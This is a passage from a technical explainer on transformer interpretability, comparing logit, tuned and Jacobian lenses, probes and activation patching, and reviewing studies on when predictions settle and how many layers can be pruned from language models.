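In the example with three entries, the 3 at layer 20 could represent the answer 8 in another form, in which case the logit lens misses an answer that is already there. It could also represent "spider", which a later layer uses to look up the number of legs. Training might teach A_l to turn "spider" into "8" as well, and then the tuned lens would report an answer that the model hasn't worked out yet. Such shortcuts are limited, because the same A_l and b_l are used for every text and can learn only those that help on average.

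*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-space study, reports this problem in practice. On prompts with an unstated step, the tuned lens tended to show the output instead of the intermediate item. The researchers found it less useful for detecting such items than either the logit lens or their own Jacobian lens, which multiplies the stream by the averaged Jacobian J_l before unembedding it. The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with J_l replaced by the identity matrix. The two agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones.

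Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose the untrained lens for a similar reason in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*. They wanted to know how close the stream was to a form that the unembedding can read. A lens trained to compensate for the later layers would instead show what the stream was going to become. The *Tuned Lens* software documentation similarly describes the trained lens's purpose as showing the best prediction one can make from a layer's representation.

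The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, not the correct answers, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) made use of this with sequences from an artificial random process, whose correct next-token probabilities can be calculated. The tuned lens readings at early to middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's final output was. The lens wasn't trained on the correct probabilities, and merely copying the final output would have given less accurate readings, so a nearly optimal prediction must have been decodable from the stream at those layers.

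Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on information that the model uses. They searched for the directions in the stream that most affected the lens, then erased each one and ran the rest of the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses, but it doesn't settle the "spider" case, because "spider" matters to the model's output too.

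A trained lens can also produce a guess when the stream contains no information about the text. The best it could then do is output each token's average frequency, and b_l alone is enough for that. This matters for interpreting *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, in which Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found with the tuned lens that early predictions are mostly very common tokens. With the logit lens, most were rare tokens. To test whether the lens's training had caused the pattern, they retrained it on Pythia 6.9B with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers, so its frequency in training doesn't fully explain the result. But it remains hard to say how much of such a guess comes from the model and how much from the lens.

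The logit lens is a stricter test than the tuned lens of whether a model has its answer early. If the logit lens shows the final answer at layer 20, the answer is already in the form that the output requires, though an answer it doesn't show may still be there in another form. If the tuned lens shows the answer early, we know only that it can be decoded from that layer.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on the stream at a single layer:

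p = softmax(W h_l + c).

The researcher chooses the labels that a probe learns to predict, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, the part of speech, or the answer to a question. The probe also learns its own output matrix W, whereas the tuned lens keeps the model's unembedding.

If a probe has high accuracy, the information can be extracted from that layer. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) notes that this standard is often too easy to meet, especially for simple classifications in wide streams. With 8,192 dimensions, a linear probe can generally fit any yes-or-no labelling of 8,000 examples, even a random one, so only its accuracy on new examples is evidence that the layer contains the information. Even then, the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. A probe trained to predict the number of legs might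 succeed as soon as attention has brought "webs" to the last position, because "webs" usually goes with 8 in its training examples.

Probes are therefore better at showing what the residual stream contains than at showing at which layer the model has its answer. According to course notes from the Bau Lab, probes can detect only what someone has defined labels for, and they may not reflect how the model itself does its task.

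### Activation patching

Lenses and probes only observe the residual stream. Activation patching changes the stream and measures the effect on the output, so it can show whether the model uses the information in it.

Curth and colleagues apply it to short family stories that end with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". They run the model on the original story and on a modified one in which a single relation differs, say "father" instead of "brother", so that the correct answer changes. Then they run the modified story again, but replace the residual stream at one layer and one token position with the one from the original story, and let the remaining layers continue from there.

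Let o be the model's top prediction for the original story, c its top prediction for the modified one, and D the logit of o minus the logit of c. The normalised recovery score is

R = max(0, (D_patched − D_modified) / (D_original − D_modified)).

If D is 4 for the original story, −2 for the modified one and 2.5 after the patch, then R = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so the patch has restored three quarters of the difference. The score makes sense only if the two stories lead to different predictions, so Curth and colleagues exclude pairs that don't.

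Patching the embedding of the changed word always gives a score of 1, because it turns the modified story back into the original. At higher layers, the score at this position falls once later tokens have received information about the word and stopped attending to it. At the last position, the score starts near 0 and rises to 1 by the final layer. If it reaches 1 at layer 45, the last position already contains everything about the changed word that will affect the prediction. If the score is low at both positions in some layers, the information is probably in other tokens' residual streams at those layers.

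But a score of 1 at the last position doesn't mean the model has computed the answer there. The stream might contain only "brother" and the other relations, which later layers might still have to combine. Patching also tests only the fact that differs between the two stories, and it is slow because every combination of position and layer needs its own run. A story of 100 tokens in a model with 40 layers needs 4,000 runs for each changed word.

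Gupta and colleagues used patching to check the tuned lens. They recorded the stream at the answer position while the model classified a text as positive or negative, then inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they patched a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The layer where the output switches shows when the stream begins to determine which set of options the answer comes from.

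The tuned lens estimates this layer as the first one at which the top-ranked tokens are exactly the available options. The two estimates agreed for GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not for Llama3-8B, where other tokens such as "neutral" stayed among the top-ranked and delayed the lens estimate. This comparison tests the lens only on the set of options, so it doesn't show that the lens can detect when the model has chosen between A and B.

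### Stopping at layer l

Another approach treats each layer as if it were the last. Researchers take the top token from a lens at layer l as the model's answer and plot how often that answer is right at each layer. This differs from layer skipping, where the layers above the skipped ones still run.

The curve depends on what counts as right. Gupta and colleagues count how often the token matches the model's own final output. Curth and colleagues compare it with the correct answer in two ways. The strict version requires the correct word to rank first in the entire vocabulary. The looser version only requires it to rank above 13 other family relations, which can happen several layers earlier, while a word like "the" still ranks first.

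Accuracy can also be higher in the middle of the network than at the end. Belrose and colleagues gave three models examples with wrong labels before asking a question. When they decoded each layer with the tuned lens, accuracy peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance by the last one. The correct answer was decodable partway through the network, but the models did not output it. Measuring how often each layer's prediction matches the final output would not reveal this, because the match rate is always 100% at the last layer.

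Stopping early doesn't provide independent evidence about the lens, since the lens produces the answers. If a tuned lens predicts what later layers would do, that prediction will also count toward the measured accuracy of a model that stops at layer l and uses the lens. The result is still useful to engineers, who may not care whether the model or the lens does the last step.

### When does an answer stop changing?

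Even with a perfect lens, the date depends on whether one looks at the top token or at the whole distribution. Suppose a model has 40 layers and a vocabulary of only three tokens, "8", "6" and "4", and the lens gives these readings:

| Layer | Logits | Probabilities | KL divergence of the final output from the reading (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 20 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.12 |
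| 30 | (3, 1.5, 0) | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 40 | (4, 2, 0) | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0 |

"8" is the top token from layer 20 on, and the later layers only sharpen the distribution by doubling every logit. The model therefore has its answer at layer 20 if the criterion is the top token, at layer 30 if it is a KL divergence below 0.05, and at layer 40 if the limit is 0.01.

The better measure depends on how the model produces text. If it always picks the most probable token, the last 20 layers make no difference to this answer. If it samples from the probabilities, they reduce the chance of a "6" from 24% to 12%. Curth and colleagues found that in their family stories, by contrast, the distribution tends to spread out again in the last few layers, so the KL divergence may place an answer at a late layer even when its probability was higher earlier.

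The last choice is whether to use the first layer at which a token reaches the top or the last. If "8" had also been on top at layer 5, before "6" overtook it, the first crossing would be at layer 5 and the last at layer 20. Gupta and colleagues mainly report the first crossing, as the minimum computation that a token needs, and they found similar patterns with the last. For common words, however, the first crossing can be a coincidence. If a lens shows "the" as the top token in the first layer for most prompts, the model will seem to have its answer at that layer whenever the next word is "the". Only the last crossing shows that the top token stayed the same through the remaining layers.

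## Do models settle the answer early and carry it through the remaining layers?

The strongest version of the early-answer claim is that most final predictions rank first by the early layers and stay first, so a model would pick the same tokens without its remaining layers. The evidence supports this for some tokens, but fewer than Bricken's description suggests.

### When the top token stops changing

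Researchers use the term "saturation" for the point after which the top token stays the same through the remaining layers. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues measured it on 10,000 examples of Wikipedia text in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), using a form of the logit lens. They tested a 24-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles.

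Adding up their percentages for single layers gives these shares:

| Where the prediction saturates | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the layers | 6% | 29% |
| Second quarter | 6% | 7% |
| Third quarter | 15% | 19% |
| Last quarter | 73% | 46% |
| In the last layer alone | 34% | 15% |

A third of GPT-2's predictions needed every layer, and only about one in eight saturated in the first half. A perfect rule that stopped each forward pass at saturation would skip an average of 18% of GPT-2's layers and 38% of WikiLM's. Geva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 saturates later because it spreads the work over more layers, but the models also differ in training text and vocabulary. The logit lens can miss answers, so some of GPT-2's may have been in the stream earlier than these figures suggest.

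Geva and colleagues also studied how a token becomes the model's top prediction. Each MLP adds a sum of vectors to the residual stream, one per neuron, and each vector raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary. The researchers examined the ten largest of these vectors in each layer. When a token in GPT-2 became the top prediction and stayed there through the last layer, the largest increase to its score from any one vector averaged 8.5 and the largest decrease 4.9. When a token lost the top position, the two were almost equal, at 4.0 and 3.6. A token therefore seems to become the top prediction because a few neurons strongly raise its score, and to lose that position mostly because another token's score rises above its own.

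In the last layers of both models, some neurons mainly raise the scores of rare and unlikely tokens. Geva and colleagues propose that these neurons help pass the distribution on without changing the top tokens. That would explain how the models carry an answer through the remaining layers, but the only evidence is that these neurons are active in layers where the answer has often already settled.

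### What happens to the second and third candidates

In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended the definition of saturation from the top prediction to lower-ranked ones. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, on 60,000 tokens of news text. They kept only tokens whose top prediction had saturated by 85% of the depth, to leave enough later layers to study. The top five predictions tended to saturate in order of rank, starting with the first.

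The order is far from strict. Their measure compares every pair of places and counts ties as failures:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − other pairs) / all pairs.

The average was 0.187, so about 59% of pairs were in the expected order. A GPT2-XL with random weights scored 0.082, or about 54%.

Part of the order also follows from the definition of saturation. When a new token takes first place, the previous leader usually drops to second, so second place changes in the same layer. Second place can therefore rarely saturate before first, whatever the layers compute. This makes the result weaker evidence for Lioubashevski and colleagues' preferred explanation, that the model works on one place at a time and a kind of switch in the residual stream starts work on the next.

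Their intervention shows more about whether a model carries its answer through. They looked for two positions in the same text where GPT2-XL made the same prediction but saturated at least ten layers apart. In one example, the model predicted "artist" from layer 25 at the first position and from layer 40 at the second. When they took the stream after layer 25 at the first position and inserted it into layer 26 at the second, "artist" saturated there at layer 26 instead of layer 40. Across 200 such pairs, the prediction often saturated at the layer where they inserted the stream if that stream came from the saturation layer or a later one, and almost never did if it came from an earlier layer.

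This is good causal evidence that later layers tend to keep a settled token ranked first, even at a position where the model would normally have needed 15 more layers to produce it. It is weaker evidence for a switch, because "artist" already ranks first in a stream taken after saturation.

Layers after the top token has saturated may still improve the other candidates. Lioubashevski and colleagues looked at cases where GPT2-XL's top token was wrong. The second token was right 32% of the time if it had saturated at least seven layers before the end, but only 17% if it changed in the last layer. The two groups contain different text, so the first may be easier to predict. But if the extra layers do improve the second candidate, a system that samples its output benefits from them even after the top token has saturated.

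### Early guesses

Readings from the first layers also contain many top tokens that later layers replace. Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B as the models continued English Wikipedia passages that had been cut off at random points. They sorted each layer's top token by how common it is in Wikipedia.

In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with only about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these common tokens, and nearly all of the first layer's top-ranked tokens that were outside the hundred most common. Llama3-8B showed a similar pattern.

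Gupta and colleagues explain this by how little information the first layers have about the text. After one layer, attention has brought in information from earlier tokens only once, and the stream mostly describes the current token. The ten most common tokens make up nearly a quarter of Wikipedia, so one of them is the best guess when there is almost no other information.

About a fifth of the common guesses agree with the final prediction, but this agreement alone doesn't show that the model settled the answer early. Suppose a lens shows "the" as the top token after the first layer for 1,000 passages, and "the" is the final prediction for 200 of them. If no other token overtakes it in between, "the" saturates at layer 1 in those 200 cases. But the lens showed the same token for the other 800, so the top token at layer 1 can't distinguish the two groups, and stopping there would give the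 wrong output four times out of five.

An early prediction counts as an answer only if it depends on the text. If a small change to the passage made "a" correct instead of "the", an early answer would change too, while a guess based on frequency would stay the same. Saturation alone can't distinguish the two, so even the small shares of predictions that saturate in the first layers probably include some lucky guesses.

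The logit lens gives different early guesses, but Geva and colleagues used a form of it and also found few final predictions in place in the early layers, at least in GPT-2.

### Collecting the options before choosing one

Questions with a fixed set of answers let researchers separate the set of permitted options from the choice among them. Gupta and colleagues tracked the average rank of each option through the layers on four such tasks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge with options A to D, and SST, in which the model labels the sentiment of a film review as positive or negative. Each prompt began with four solved examples.

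The valid answer options usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the network. On MMLU, the answer letters in Pythia-6.9B then kept swapping ranks, with some bias toward A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model collects the options in the first half of its layers and reasons about which one is right in the second half.

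Their patching test supports the first part of this. Patching in a stream from an SST prompt changed the answer to an MMLU question from a letter to "positive" or "negative" only at later layers. After an earlier patch, the remaining layers could evidently still get the permitted options from the MMLU prompt through attention.

But the test can't show whether the second half reasons about the options. A model that could barely answer the questions would also move the letters into the top places and then reorder them according to its biases, and Gupta and colleagues report extreme biases of this kind in GPT2-XL. The distinction between finding the options and choosing one still matters for the early-answer claim, because a lens reading with A, B, C and D in the top four places halfway up the network shows only that the model has identified the answer format.

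### Four stages of inference

A broader division of the network comes from Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention focuses more on the previous five tokens than it does later |
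| Feature engineering | Build up information about the meaning of the text | Probes improve, but logit lens readings hardly approach the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidates for the next token | Neurons that strongly raise a few tokens appear from about halfway |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover information and adjust the distribution | Neurons that strongly lower a few tokens outnumber those that raise them |

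Lad and colleagues classify a neuron by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit. They call it a prediction neuron if most effects are small and a few are large and positive, and a suppression neuron if the few large effects are negative. Prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the model and then become rarer, while suppression neurons are most common in the last layers.

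"Ensembling" is the idea that a model combines signals from many neurons to predict the next token. Lad and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training classifiers to predict from a few of GPT-2 XL's neurons whether the next token would end in "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and some were more accurate than the model's own top prediction. Neurons can therefore contain complementary information about the next token, although the test covered only one suffix.

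If these stages are right, a typical token has no answer in the first half of the network, only information that later layers use to produce one. That fits the late saturation in GPT-2, but two things weaken the case against early answers. The apparent lack of progress in the second stage may partly come from the limits of the logit lens. The curves are also averages over a million tokens, and would hardly change if a tenth of those tokens saturated by the third layer. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and that particular kinds of token probably develop differently. A later version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, reports the same four stages across "diverse model families and sizes".

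### When later layers overturn a correct answer

Later layers can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 solved examples of a classification task, followed by a new case. In some prompts, all the labels were correct. In others, they consistently swapped the labels, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa. They then used the logit lens to read an answer from every layer.

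The table gives calibrated accuracy, averaged over 14 datasets, for full models and for models whose later layers don't write to the residual stream. Calibrated accuracy corrects for a model's general preference for one label by comparing the label's probability with its median over the dataset.

| Model | Layers kept | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, later layers removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, later layers removed |
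|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

In GPT-J, accuracy with correct and wrong labels was similar in the early layers, then diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. With wrong labels, the model was about ten points more accurate without the layers after 16. The gains for the other two models in the table were small compared with standard errors of about 1.5 points. But all 11 models in the study, including versions trained to follow instructions, did better at some intermediate layer than at the last one. Belrose and colleagues later extended this result with the tuned lens.

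The cause lies mostly in attention. Removing only the later attention heads in GPT-J raised accuracy almost as much as removing whole layers did, to 47.6%, whereas removing only the later MLPs gave 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues also found heads that work much like induction heads. They attend to earlier examples of the same class as the new case and copy the labels, including wrong ones. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of all heads, closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels and had little effect when the labels were correct.

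Whether the later layers make the answer worse depends partly on what counts as the correct answer. If 40 consistently swapped labels are read as an instruction to swap them, the last layers do the task correctly. To test whether the model merely learns a new set of labels, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Intermediate layers then did no better than chance on the sentiment task, so their success with the original labels depended on what those labels mean. Whether or not the swap counts as an instruction, the model's answer changed between the intermediate layers and the output.

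The columns for correct labels are some of the best evidence for early answers. The three models lost at most 1.5 points without the last 27% to 43% of their layers. This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that the choice among options comes late. The results may differ because Gupta and colleagues ranked the options by raw score, where a general bias towards "positive" can hide that the model already scores "positive" higher for good reviews than for bad ones. Calibration removes that bias. If so, the information needed to choose is available around the middle of the network or soon after, but the output ranking may take longer to reflect it.

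### Why the last layer may reduce confidence

A model can also keep the same top token but give it a lower probability. Lad and colleagues found that in some Pythia models, the entropy of the logit lens readings (how spread out the probabilities are) rises again in the final layers. They suggest that suppression neurons reduce excessive confidence there. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an anti-overconfidence mechanism in the last layer and calls it universal across models, tasks and numbers of solved examples in the prompt.

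Such a mechanism can take probability away from correct answers and still improve the model. Suppose that before the last layer, the top token has a probability of 95% but is right only 80% of the time, and that there is just one alternative. The average training loss is

−0.8 ln 0.95 − 0.2 ln 0.05 = 0.64.

If the last layer lowers the 95% to 80%, the loss becomes

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50.

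The correct token now gets less probability in four cases out of five, but the loss in the fifth is much smaller than before. Training therefore rewards a last layer that corrects overconfidence. The top token is the same in both calculations. A drop in the correct token's probability near the end doesn't by itself show that the later layers have damaged the answer.

### Which tokens fit the description

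The description "computed early, then passed through" fits tokens that the preceding few words almost determine. Geva and colleagues found a group of neurons, spread over all layers, that strongly promote common tokens. These neurons were mostly active when the input had no more than three tokens or when the next token was easy to infer, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. Gupta and colleagues found that function words, punctuation and the later tokens of a multi-token answer tend to become the top prediction at earlier layers than other tokens do. For such tokens, an early guess based on frequency and an early answer are often the same, so we can't always tell from lens readings which of the two the model has.

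Models also settle the answer early and keep it in many simple classification tasks, if "early" means well before the last layer. GPT-J reached nearly its final accuracy after 16 of its 28 layers when the examples in the prompt were correct. When the examples are misleading, the model may have the correct answer at the same depth and then lose it in later layers.

The idea that models settle the answer early doesn't fit the large share of ordinary tokens that saturate near the end, including the third of GPT-2's predictions that changed in the last layer. It also fits badly when an answer depends on several steps. In the J-space experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, the result of a sum became readable at a later layer than the intermediate values.

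Bricken's 2025 version was more specific, referring to answers the model already knows and to "the first few layers". Geva and colleagues found that only 4% of GPT-2's predictions saturated in the first three layers, though 26% of WikiLM's did. Gupta and colleagues' tests of factual recall are closer to what Bricken described, because they counted only questions the models answered correctly. Even single-token answers first became the top prediction at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, which is about halfway or later in these 32-layer models.

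## How many layers can be removed before a model fails?

If a model carries a finished answer through its later layers unchanged, deleting some of those layers should do little harm. Researchers have tested this on many open models, and the result depends on the task. Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, kept most of its score on the MMLU knowledge test until almost half of them were removed. Its score on the GSM8K math problems fell with any deletion.

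### Why a residual network tolerates the loss of a layer

The usual explanation comes from image recognition. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, as the sublayers of a transformer do:

y_i = y_{i−1} + f_i(y_{i−1}).

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, traced the output back through the blocks. With three blocks, it is

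y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_1) + f_3(y_2),

where y_1 already contains the output of block 1, and y_2 the outputs of blocks 1 and 2.

At every block, information can go through the block or around it. Three blocks therefore give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output, and n blocks give 2^n. The paths are easiest to see if each block only multiplies by a matrix F_i, because the equations then combine into a simple sum:

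y_3 = y_0 + F_1y_0 + F_2y_0 + F_3y_0 + F_2F_1y_0 + F_3F_1y_0 + F_3F_2y_0 + F_3F_2F_1y_0.

Deleting block 2 removes the four terms that contain F_2. The other four, y_0, F_1y_0, F_3y_0 and F_3F_1y_0, do not change. A stack without the additions computes only F_3F_2F_1y_0, so deleting any block changes its only term.

Losing half the paths can still be serious, depending on how much the blocks write. Suppose y_0 is 1 and each block multiplies its input by 0.1. Removing block 2 lowers the residual network's output from 1.1³ = 1.331 to 1.21, a drop of 9%, while the plain stack's output rises from 0.001 to 0.01. But if each block multiplied by 1, the residual network's output would halve, from 8 to 4. Real blocks are also non-linear, and deleting one changes what the later ones write, so the paths don't separate as neatly as in this example.

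Veit and colleagues compared two networks that classify small images, a residual network of 54 blocks and a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections. Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced it to guessing. Deleting a single block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image. With ten blocks deleted, fewer than one in a thousand of the original paths through the network remained, but the error rate was only about 20%. Shuffling the blocks also raised the error gradually.

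### Deleting one layer of a language model

Language models behave much like Veit's residual network. Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely increased perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better). Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models typically kept 72 to 95% of their original predictions, and those with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so the order of neighbouring layers seems to matter less than their presence.

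Removing a model's first layer makes it spread its probability over a great many tokens. Lad and colleagues therefore regard this layer as an extension of the embedding that prepares the residual stream for the later layers.

The last layer is often important too. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, removed all or part of it from Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity on 100 samples from books. Removing the whole layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only the attention sublayer raised it to 7.65, and removing only the MLP raised it to 12.35. They suggest treating the last MLP as part of the unembedding.

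### Choosing which layers to delete

Engineers delete layers to make models smaller and faster, and call this pruning. ShortGPT ranks layers by a score called Block Influence. If x_i is the residual stream as it enters layer i, the score is

BI_i = 1 − average of (x_i · x_{i+1}) / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_{i+1}‖).

Men and colleagues measure the cosine of the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer, then average it over tokens in a sample of text. A layer's score is one minus this average, so a layer that leaves the stream's direction unchanged scores 0. They delete the layers with the lowest scores.

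Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, remove a block of n neighbouring layers instead. They choose the block across which the stream turns least, using the angle itself:

d = (1/π) arccos( (x_ℓ · x_{ℓ+n}) / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_{ℓ+n}‖) ).

If the stream before and after a layer has a cosine similarity of 0.98, the layer's Block Influence is 0.02 and the angular distance is 0.064. "The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers" found the smallest angular distances in the deeper layers of most of the models it studied, but the final layer changed the stream so much that the paper advises against ever removing it.

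Men and colleagues show that deep layers get low scores even in a model with random weights, because the stream grows with depth. A low score therefore doesn't prove that training left a layer idle. Suppose that the embedding and every write have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The first write then gives a cosine of √(1/2) = 0.71 and a Block Influence of 0.29. Just before the 64th write, the stream has length 8, so that write gives a cosine of √(64/65) = 0.992 and a score of only 0.008. *Void in Language Models* (2025) reports that some researchers call the resulting weakness of deep layers the "curse of depth" and attribute it to pre-normalisation.

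Still, the scores are useful for pruning. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy stayed fairly flat as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to chance. The fall came at these points:

| Models | Share of layers removed when MMLU collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B to 70B) | 45 to 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen (first generation) | 20% |

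These figures include a short retraining after the deletion, which the researchers call healing. Without it, the collapse came slightly earlier.

All of these models date from 2023, so the percentages don't show how much could be cut from a current model. Gromov and colleagues suspected that models trained on more text for their size might tolerate less cutting. Some newer work removes parts smaller than a whole layer. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removes attention heads that attend mostly to the marker at the start of the text. These heads were concentrated in the deeper layers, and accuracy stayed near its original level without them.

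Men and colleagues also pruned Mamba and RWKV, which aren't transformers. With a quarter of their layers removed, Mamba 2.8B kept 90% of its average score and RWKV 7B kept 73%. Attention can't be the reason for this tolerance, but the gap between the two models shows that residual connections alone don't determine how many layers a network can lose.

### Which abilities go first

The average score hides large differences between tasks. These are results for Llama 2 7B after ShortGPT removed 9 of its 32 layers, without retraining:

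| Test | Task | Full model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose among four answers | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a text | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| CHID | Choose the right Chinese idiom | 41.7 | 24.7 |
| XSum | Write a short summary of an article | 19.4 | 0.7 |

The pruned 7B model could still answer MMLU questions but could hardly write a summary. The larger 13B model summarized better after pruning, scoring 17.6 on XSum, compared with 23.5 before. Men and colleagues also removed nine layers from a compressed copy of the 7B model. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 43.2 to 43.4, but its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 40.78. This means that the geometric mean of the probability it gave the correct next token fell to about a fifth of its previous value.

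Both results are possible because many evaluations of MMLU compare only the probabilities of the letters A to D. Suppose the full model gives the correct letter, B, a probability of 90%. After pruning, B gets 9%, the other three letters get 11% in total with no more than 4% each, and unrelated tokens get 80%. The answer is still marked correct because B is more likely than A, C or D. But the loss on this token has risen from 0.11 to 2.41 nats, and if the pruned model generated text freely, it would usually produce something other than a letter.

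Longer answers also give errors more chances to occur. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens and a single bad token makes it wrong. If pruning raises the chance that each token is bad from 0.1% to 1%, the share of correct solutions falls from 90% to 37%, while the share of correct one-token answers falls only from 99.9% to 99%. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulating in this way caused the collapse on XSum.

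Gromov and colleagues used Llama 2 70B to test whether removing layers does more damage when the model has to write a longer answer. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy stayed flat over a wide range of deletions, much as it had without the reasoning. Accuracy fell immediately on GSM8K, which also requires written steps, and on HellaSwag, where the model writes nothing. The researchers conclude that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

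The MMLU result, however, is weak evidence against accumulating errors. The full model scored only about 43% when it reasoned in writing, against 69% when it answered directly, so the written steps evidently didn't help. A mistake in those steps may also leave the multiple-choice answer unchanged, whereas a wrong sum in GSM8K usually makes the final answer wrong. HellaSwag is a poor measure of reasoning too, since it tests common sense about everyday situations. Evaluations usually score it by the probability the model assigns to each whole continuation, so its decline may reflect damage to ordinary next-token prediction. The drop on GSM8K is clear, but these tests don't separate lost reasoning ability from accumulated errors.

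### Reordering layers and running them side by side

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged the middle layers of Llama 2 7B without retraining. They compare the layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding a few strokes or none. If the painters share a style, the picture may still come out well when one is absent or two swap places.

In one study, researchers skipped a transformer's middle layers, ran them in reverse or random order, ran them in parallel by giving them all the same input and averaging the results, or replaced them all with copies of the centre layer. Averaged over several benchmarks, random order did the least damage, followed by reverse order, running the layers in parallel, and skipping them. Repeating the centre layer was by far the worst.

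The model did better with its middle layers in the wrong order than without them, so these layers do contribute something. The failure of the repeated layer also shows that they aren't interchangeable. They seem to use a common format but do different work. *No Free Swap* (2026) calls layer redundancy "protocol-dependent" in its subtitle, which fits these results because the same layer looks expendable in one test and essential in another.

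Running the layers in parallel lowered scores most on GSM8K. In one example, the model had to work out the cost of three sets of clothes. With roughly three middle layers in parallel, it still set up the right multiplications but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 and 42 × 3 as 142. Sun and colleagues infer that the order of layers matters more for mathematics than for tests of common sense. This would be expected if one layer needs a partial result from the layer before it.

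Running layers in parallel and averaging their outputs removes their order, but it also shrinks what each layer writes. With three layers, each write is a third of its normal size. Sun and colleagues found that passing the average through the same layers several times helped, and that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They suggest that some layers add something only once others have prepared the input. The repeated passes would also restore the size of the writes, so the lost order may not be the only cause of the arithmetic errors.

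### Does removable mean unused?

When a layer is deleted, other parts of the model may compensate, so a small effect doesn't prove that the layer was idle. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention sublayer with its output from unrelated prompts. In one example, when they did this at layer 18, attention at layer 20 raised the logit of the model's original answer more than it normally does. Some later MLPs, which usually lower that logit, lowered it less.

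Dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, could teach the network to compensate for missing parts. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so its compensation must have another cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads. Their definition is

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect on it.

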